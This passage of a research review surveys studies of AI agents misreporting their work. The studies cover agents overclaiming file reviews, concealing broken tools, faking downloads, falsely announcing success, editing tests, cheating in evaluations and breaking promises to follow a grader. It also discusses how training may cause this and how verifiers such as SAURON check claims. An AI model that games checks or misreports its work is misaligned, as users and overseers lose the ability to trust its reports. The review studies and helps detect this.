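To test whether a partial review could still find everything important, Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the five scenarios, such as a billing service that stores and returns full payment-card numbers, or a fraud alarm whose response is switched off. For each defect, they recorded every line an agent would need to see. They also confirmed that a model could find the defect when given only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing after they repaired it.

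Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that left a gap unmentioned and 58.2% for agents that overclaimed. The main reason is that agents rarely report a defect without seeing all the evidence for it. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of its evidence had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, but this doesn't show that honesty makes agents worse at reviewing. The figure pools all five scenarios, and admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to detect. Agents also weren't randomly assigned to admit or conceal their gaps, so the runs may differ in other ways. The same caution applies to the 1.8 ratio. The figure does show that an agent can admit a gap without having covered the important parts.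 The admission is still useful because the user knows the review is unfinished and can ask for the rest.

The figure also suggests a difficulty for training. A grader that rewarded only the number of defects found would have given the admitting reviews in this sample the lowest average score, below the overclaiming ones.

An agent can read the evidence and still file a false report, which a count of opened files can't detect. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification.

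### When agents must delegate

Some of the agents had passed parts of the review to subagents, and Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs to test the effect of delegating. They told six Claude and GPT models either to delegate substantial parts of the work or to do all of it themselves, with 600 runs under each instruction.

Reviews improved when agents were required to use subagents. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 80.7% without the requirement. This share rose significantly for the Claude models, while for the GPT models it was at least 90% either way.

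Delegation changes which reviews end up incomplete, and those that remain incomplete may have smaller gaps that are easier to overlook, so it is too early to conclude that delegation makes agents less honest. Claude Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews with delegation. Across all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, although for Claude Sonnet 5 they rose slightly, from 45 to 48. Subagents can also introduce errors, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

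These percentages are not estimates for everyday use. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and deliberately made them demanding, with large collections, nested folders and evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between developers. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

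### Tasks that no agent could finish

OverclaimBench does not show whether agents are more forthcoming when something outside their control stops them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven models on 200 tasks involving broken tools and missing or unsuitable files. The judge counted a response as honest if the agent reported the problem, or if it disclosed that it had guessed or invented a file.

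When the file-reading tool was broken, the models failed to report this in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. When the file opened but didn't contain the necessary information, the average was 76.4%. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a file with a similar name was next to it. In 53.6% of cases, the models used the wrong file without saying so.

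In the most elaborate deceptions, agents faked downloads. Guo and colleagues asked agents to download a document that didn't exist and then carry out a second task. In 45% of cases, the agent wrote a document itself, saved it under the requested name and let the user believe it was the original.

GPT-5 never concealed that a document didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to specific training against deception. But it concealed a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases and a missing download tool in 72.5%. Honesty about one kind of impossible task evidently doesn't carry over to all of them.

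The wording of the request also affected how often models reported failures. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the worst-performing models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same models still concealed 25–50% of failures. The required format therefore probably explains some of the concealment, but far from all of it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

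### Claims that the end state contradicts

Agents also fail at tasks that are possible, and they may not know it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the end state in 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents change flights, issue refunds and fix phone problems. A false success is a run in which the agent says it completed an action but the database shows that the task failed.

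Agents failed in 1,730 runs, and Advani classified 616 of these as false successes, or 35.6% of the failures and 6.2% of all runs. The share of failures classified this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

False success is broader than overclaiming. An agent that refunds the wrong amount and then announces the refund has made a mistake, but it did attempt the action it reported. Advani's method can't always separate these cases, because it searches failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed" without checking each claimed action. Human readers agreed with its labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

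Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the phone independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such setting, had just 15 false successes, and differed from the other settings in many ways.

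On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so their claims don't have to be inferred from their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents had recorded success in 75.8%. This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded failure, and the models were older, such as GPT-4o. False reports of success were most common on the easiest tasks (88.2% of failures, against 70.1% on the hardest), so difficulty alone doesn't explain them. On easy tasks, agents often declared success after very little exploration.

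Advani then tested whether judging models could pick out the false successes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, none of the five judges scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even when given the full task specification. Like the judges that accepted invented progress, they tended to trust confident language. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. A developer who reviewed the 10% of runs the classifier ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs flagged by the classifier would be false alarms.

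Such a classifier might be useful for monitoring but would be a poor source of reward. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, the verdicts of both classifiers and judges changed in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent in training could learn to change verdicts in the same way.

False reports also seem mostly to overstate what the agent did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports on those tasks, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine false reports, the agent wrote that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. Random memory lapses would probably lead some agents to report less than they had done, but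 nine cases are too few to rule out that explanation.

### What developers notice

In all of these studies, the researchers set the tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead analysed 20,574 real coding sessions that developers had made public. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that an upload had succeeded when it had failed.

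This is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so developers caught a false report in at most 18% of sessions, assuming each episode came from a different session. The true rate of false reports could be higher, because developers don't object to false reports they believe. It could also be lower, because the category includes honest mistakes, such as an agent mistakenly reporting that a button works.

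Developers complained less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of their complaints. Tang and colleagues suggest that correct code may be easier to reward than honest reporting. The evidence that the share grew is fairly weak, though. When they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Misreporting is more common in command-line sessions, which make up more of the later data, so part of the overall increase may come from the change in session types.

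Many false claims appear to start from real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the false claims, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent's work had achieved. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, so the developer's request was not met. Checking that the agent had run the tests would not have caught this error.

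### Why a low cheating rate is not enough

Developers and testers publish more figures on cheating than on false reports. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied both in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking these rules or going outside the scope of the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

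AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described the action but considered it allowed. Still, the result makes it doubtful that users can find out about cheating just by asking. The test also differs from an ordinary final report, in which nobody has asked the agent about cheating.

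The latest cheating measurements look much better for some models. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 25 scenarios in which an agent could exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

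These rates depend a lot on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, at 11%. The next lowest rate was 39%.

Even a cheating rate of zero wouldn't show that an agent's reports are accurate, because an agent can overclaim without cheating, as the one that opened 25 of 40 files did. The figures from Gray Swan and OverclaimBench also cover different models, so the 0.8% can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has the reporting problems that Smyth and colleagues found in GPT-5.6.

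Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the models falsely claimed to have completed work. The newsletter Transformer describes another test, in which OpenAI tempted Astra to cheat on hard problems and it never did. Ryan Greenblatt was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost zero. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but the pressure there comes from instructions to assert something false, which the agents in OverclaimBench never received.

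The developer figures closest to a false-completion rate come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Opus 4.8 3.7% and Fable 5 4.6%. Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. This may be because a failed test leaves an error message in the trace and an unopened file does not, so a model could learn to report the failures it sees without learning to track what it skipped.

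## Whether training causes the misreporting

Lang and colleagues showed that training can reward an agent for hiding its failures, and the surveys of agents found that misreporting is common. These findings don't show how much of the misreporting comes from training, since agents might also misreport because they lose track of their own work. The most direct test is to change the reward, or what a model believes about the reward, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers have tried both, but neither experiment measured false claims about finished work.

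### Convincing a hurried judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made people worse at judging the models' output. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the output people approved was correct.

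The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. But a pilot study showed that people typically tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's unit tests. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average.

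People then judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
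|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases of 18 to 24 points can't come from the trained model failing on different problems. The judges also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

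The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the sort of tests people write. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The judge rejected the original model's program after the first test but approved the trained model's, which passed every test the judge wrote.

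Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which required the correct answer or a program that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than under the flawed reward. This comparison is the strongest part of the causal case because it suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase.

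### The dispute over missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found what they consider major bugs. In question answering, neither reward model received the passage. Each saw only the question, the two answers and the argument it was scoring, so it could reward the argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained saw only about the first tenth of each passage, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

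The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three cases, question answering with the general reward model. With the original setup, they reproduced the pattern in the training data, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose above 70% as the reward increased.

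The missing text doesn't explain the whole difference, though. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The newer model or the prompts must therefore have mattered too, which suggests that the original result is fragile. But the team counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell, which excludes a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance. Detecting that would have required human judges, and they did not repeat the human study.

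The original researchers defend the flaws in the reward models as part of the design in a reply published with the reanalysis. They write that they withheld the passage to simulate a judge with no time to check a long article, and that truncation is common in popular training software. They also point out that they never prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning these design choices.

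The objection seems right for standard training, since a developer would normally supply the passage. The question-answering results are still relevant to graders that receive only a report, because the reward model received the argument without the evidence. The comparison with agents is imperfect, though, because an agent that skipped 15 files could have opened them, whereas this model usually could not read the rest of the passage.

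The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. The model trained to pass all the tests presumably worked under the same length limits, and its wrong programs misled people much less. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they dispute how much this experiment reveals about the size of the effect in ordinary training.

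### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) varied what models believed about the reward, rather than the reward itself as Wen and colleagues did. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers.

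The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They generated thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents describing an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of the easier method of stating the preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

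If $f$ is some behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the measurement is the difference between how often the two copies show the behaviour:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of $f$ in the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. A positive gap means the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the developer's. An earlier version that changed beliefs about only one party failed because models inferred the other parties probably wanted the same thing.

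To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without using it.

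| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one late run, the model reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user. The gap also widened on a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report.

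The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents stating that the grader rewards completion, but those documents did not make it more dishonest, since it broke the promise about as often before reading them. The opposite documents reduced the rate to 9%. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below where it started, perhaps because they all discussed honesty at length. So the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate by itself.

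Comparing two checkpoints isn't a controlled experiment, because a model changes in many ways during training. The later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, for example, but that should have widened the gap whichever two parties the documents set against each other. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the gap grew mainly when one party was the grader. It changed comparatively little for other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues also considered longer reasoning and several other explanations, but none adequately accounted for the change.

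A second comparison used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with tests the models could edit. The models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks. In a harmless choice of coding style, a model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a model based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to do that. But the original models had received no extra training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from that of additional reinforcement learning on coding.

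Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks are short. They had to revise the documents and the fine-tuning method extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method failed. The fine-tuning might also change the model in unintended ways. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

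The experiment suggests a plausible intermediate step between training and misreporting. Reinforcement learning apparently made one model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. If such a model learns that graders reward reports that look complete, it has a reason to write them. The experiment didn't test whether o3 learned this from its actual graders.

### OpenAI's account of o3

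A pre-release version of o3 made false claims about its own actions, for instance that it had run code on a laptop when it had no tool for running code. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the most direct statement about the cause of misreporting in a deployed model, and OpenAI is well placed to know because it built the graders. Still, it is an explanation after the fact, not a controlled test, which would compare o3 with a version trained under better graders.

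OpenAI's remedy provides a little more evidence. The company trained models on tasks they could not complete and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reports that this reduced the false claims. But when Smyth and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6 models on file reviews, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because a file review is tedious rather than impossible, and a model may not apply what it learned from impossible tasks. There was also no GPT-5.6 without the remedy for comparison, so the rate might otherwise have been even higher.

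### Apparent success as a learned habit

Ryan Greenblatt, an outside observer, reached a similar diagnosis, attributing apparent-success-seeking mainly to the grading of hard-to-check tasks. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suggests that the tendency is more a collection of habits that earned reward in training, together with motivated reasoning, than a plan or a single goal.

The argument rests on the pattern of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 in particular typically skipped the harder parts of a task, where a failure would have been visible, and parts that a program can't easily check. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving such parts out and not mentioning it. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous operations. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing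 tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the agent described the result in its report as an "additive approach".

Greenblatt also found that agents typically admitted the gap at once when asked whether they had followed all the instructions. This suggests they had not lost track of their work, since an agent that had should have trouble answering. But the question may have prompted a new check, so the admission doesn't prove that they took the gap into account when writing the report. In AISI's tests, by contrast, models did not reliably acknowledge cheating when asked.

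Greenblatt had no access to the training data or the graders, and acknowledges that in many of the examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is misalignment and how much is lack of ability. Greenblatt is also unsure how much of it would disappear if developers fixed the incentives in their current training tasks. The essay is best read as a hypothesis that fits detailed observations by one heavy user, whose tasks were unusually difficult.

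Stopping early and hiding it may have different causes. Greenblatt suggests that agents stop early because training penalized long runs or cut them off, and Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which training on short interactions led agents to quit too soon. A penalty on length would explain why an agent opens only 25 of 40 files, but not why it then writes that it reviewed them all.

### Two ways training could go wrong

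Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false report. The first is specification gaming, here in the form of reward hacking. The agent left work unfinished during training, and the grader couldn't distinguish a false claim of completion from a true one. Training might even have penalized honesty by scoring a report that admitted partial coverage lower than one that claimed full coverage.

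The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an objective that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose each training review contained only five files, and the agent always opened all five and truthfully said so. It would have deserved every reward, but "finish the review" and "say the review is finished" would have earned the same rewards, so training could have taught it either objective. The difference would appear only when the agent received 40 files and finishing took much more work.

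The explanations imply different remedies. In the five-file example, giving the grader the trace would not change the scores, because the trace would show five opened files every time. The developer would have to add longer reviews that the agent often leaves unfinished. But if the grader still read only the reports on these reviews, false claims would start to earn reward, and the developer would have replaced goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming. The developer would therefore need to add the longer reviews and also give the grader the trace.

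The table sets out what each explanation predicts, along with a third, that the agent simply can't keep track of what it has done.

| | The grader could not tell | Claim and work never differed in training | The agent cannot keep track |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports during training | Common and often rewarded | Rare | Common, whether or not rewarded |
| False reports in use | Most common on work the grader could not check | Most common on work longer or more tedious than in training | Most common where records are long or confusing |
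| Retraining on the same tasks with a grader that checks the trace | Fewer false reports | No change | Fewer only if the agent can learn to keep track |

The first row would be the easiest to check, but only developers have the training runs. OpenAI's account of o3 and Greenblatt's observation that agents skip the parts that programs can't check both fit the first column. The file reviews fit the first two columns about equally well, because reviewing files is tedious and the work is hard to grade from a report. A better test would use tasks with only one of these properties. Only specification gaming predicts many false reports on short tasks that the training grader couldn't check, while only goal misgeneralisation predicts many on very long tasks of a kind that a program had always checked thoroughly in training.

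The two can also operate in the same model, since developers train on many kinds of tasks. Højmark and colleagues' results fit either one. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader could have learned to do so on tasks where the grader was wrong, as the models that edited their tests apparently did, or on tasks where the grader was right and following it happened to work.

Reporting may also decline because training doesn't reward it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents trained on collective rewards and then tested in situations such as pressure to approve an unsafe product. The agents continued to recognise the problems and refused to take part, but in two of three oversight scenarios they reported to humans less as training went on. One hypothesis in the paper is that this happened because nothing in training rewarded the agents for contacting anyone outside their group, though the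 experiments don't isolate the cause. Omissions in final reports might have a similar cause. If an agent was never rewarded for mentioning that it hadn't opened a file, it could stop mentioning it, even if training never rewarded a false statement.

### When the agent cannot tell

Lack of ability clearly explains some false reports, such as when an agent refunds the wrong amount without noticing. It also fits the hasty claims of success that Advani found on easy tasks. Smyth and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the model signed off on defective proofs because it reconstructed a familiar argument from memory instead of checking the one it was given.

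Poor tracking explains the file reviews less well. The files fit into the context window of every proprietary model, and the agent had access to the record of what it had opened. If poor tracking were the main cause, more capable models should mislead less often when they leave a review incomplete. Smyth and colleagues found no such effect within either the Claude or the GPT models, although with only three models in each family, they could have missed a modest one. Agents also claimed to have reviewed everything at similar rates regardless of how much they had read, even when they had seen under a tenth of the material. It is harder to understand how an agent could lose track of more than 200 files than of three.

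In all the false reports in AgentSWE, the agent claimed too much, which we would not expect from random memory lapses. Lack of ability could still explain this pattern, because an agent that has lost track of its work may write what such reports usually contain, and they usually describe the review as finished. Its errors would then all be overstatements, even if training had never rewarded exaggeration.

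Some false reports may come from a misunderstanding of the word "completed". *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested how agents report their progress during a task. One experiment changed the context so that the agent could no longer continue and was no longer responsible for the task. False reports of completion rose in all nine systems tested, by between 9.2 and 87.6 percentage points, although the state of the task had not changed. The agents may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for them to do. They could misread the word this way without having been trained on a flawed reward, and clearer status labels might fix part of the problem. This misunderstanding can't explain a false claim like "I reviewed all 40 files", which describes what the agent did.

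To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to train copies of the same agent on the same long reviews. Some copies would have a grader that reads only the final report, and others would have one that also checks which files the agent opened. If both groups overclaimed equally often, the grader's limited view could not be the main cause. Smyth and colleagues left this test out of scope, and neither Wen and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues trained agents this way. The case that training causes overclaiming in current agents therefore still depends on combining experiments on other kinds of dishonesty with OpenAI's account of its own graders.

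## Graders that check the result and the record for themselves

Developers can use graders that don't rely on the agent's account of its work. They can test the finished product, compare the end state with a target, read the record of the agent's actions, or combine these checks. Each check misses failures that another would catch. Researchers have measured those misses fairly well on recorded runs, but they know much less about what happens when such a grader is used to train an agent.

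### Testing the finished product

Unit tests catch code that doesn't work and take almost no resources to run, but they miss any behaviour nobody wrote a test for. When Greenblatt's agent wrote new functions and left the program using the old ones, every existing test passed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit by Shreshth Rajan found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect solution.

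A program can also test a document's claims if it can recompute them. For the weekly report with the wrong completion rate, the check that Feng and colleagues describe recalculates the rate from the spreadsheet and returns a receipt: expected 78%, observed 92%, fail. The receipt shows whether the number was wrong or the check couldn't open the file.

A check may be faulty, for instance because it reads the wrong column. Feng and colleagues therefore test each check on examples that should pass, examples with a planted error, and near misses. They accept a repair only if it fixes a failure and the check still judges correctly every example it got right before. Language models label the examples, so this process would not catch a systematic labelling error. For about 80% of pairs of outputs on two benchmarks, the finished checks did not reverse the official grader's ranking. Feng and colleagues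 used the checks to revise and select outputs, not to train an agent.

### Comparing the end state with a target

A product test doesn't show what else the agent changed. The benchmark in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) checks for this by replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and comparing the result with the database the agent left behind. The comparison catches missing bookings, refunds of the wrong amount, and changes nobody requested.

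A grader that reads the state directly also avoids perceptual errors. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders on 120 runs in desktop software. A program that read the exact state of each application agreed with human graders on 113 runs, while a judging model that worked from the trace agreed on 95. Some of the agents' mistakes were visually small, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

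When a program cannot easily read the state of the software, a grader can inspect it directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProRe, a system that breaks the evaluation into small tasks and carries them out in the live software. The survey reports that this made rewards more precise and agents more successful after training.

An agent can reach the correct end state despite skipping a required step or taking a forbidden one. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined customer-service runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. They used GPT-5 to check whether the agents had followed company policy, respected the customer's wishes and described their own actions accurately. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 27–78% of the successes contained a violation.

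That range needs some caution because a single violation disqualified a run, a model judged the violations, and a manual review of 131 cases found flaws in the benchmark. Violations also differ greatly in importance. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which examined runs with a perfect end-state score, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself, such as adding $248 and $259, instead of using the required calculator. It got the right answer, but the user had no protection against a mistake.

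### Reading the trace

The trace shows what the agent opened and changed, and in what order, so it would expose the 25-file review. It also shows whether an agent checked a customer's identity before or after issuing a refund.

However, an accurate trace can end in a wrong result. Suppose an agent issues a refund and the payment tool returns "success", but a software fault leaves the database unchanged. The customer doesn't get the refund, but a grader that reads only the trace would pass the run. Evidence is also easy to overlook in a long trace, and the agent's narration can sway a judging model.

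### How SAURON checks a claim

SAURON is a verifier that reads both the end state and the trace. Its developers, at the AI data company Scale AI and the University of Arizona, released it in October 2026. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, explain it with a household budget. A user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but the trace contains 51 events and the rubric has 30 criteria. Three of them are:

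- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data that the agent retrieved.
- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total.

A small language model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. The Amazon and Chase criteria belong together because both depend on the same account lookup. The small model also writes a short summary of the run, which helps the next model decide where to look but doesn't count as evidence.

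A second model, the investigator, then searches the end state and the trace. It never receives the whole trace. For example, a broad query finds the account lookup, and a narrower one retrieves the figure the lookup returned. The software limits each answer to 24,000 characters and gives the investigator read-only access. In the example, the saved report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, while the account data in the trace gives $1,832.48.

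To use a finding, the investigator must submit it as a claim, with one of twelve evidence types and the location of the source. For example, the claim that the savings goal is $20,000 has the type "state value match", and its source location is the budget field that stores the goal.

The software fetches the source from that location and checks the claim against it. It compares exact values mechanically. A claim that needs interpretation, such as that the report attributes overspending to one-off purchases, goes to a separate model call. That call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence the answer. If the claim fails, the investigator receives the reason and can revise the claim. In the example, SAURON can't retrieve the source cited for the claim that the agent emailed the report, so it rejects the claim.

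Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion, and SAURON accepts it only if verified claims support it. The agent met two criteria because the savings goal is correct and it consulted the Chase account in time. It failed the Amazon criterion because the two verified totals differ by $685.48. A comparison with a target would have caught this error only if someone had worked out the right total beforehand.

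If a criterion concerns "all" or "every" item, the evidence has to cover the whole set, so in the 40-file review, proof that the agent opened 25 files would not be enough. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that something never happened, so to establish that an agent never called a particular tool, the software scans every recorded call. If the investigator runs out of budget, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence was missing.

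These checks help only with what the rubric covers. If the rubric has no criterion for whether the agent opened every file or whether its final report is true, the agent can overclaim without losing reward.

### Accuracy and cost on recorded runs

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 recorded runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. Two people graded 2,586 criteria and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior grader settled the rest. The agent failed about 30% of the criteria.

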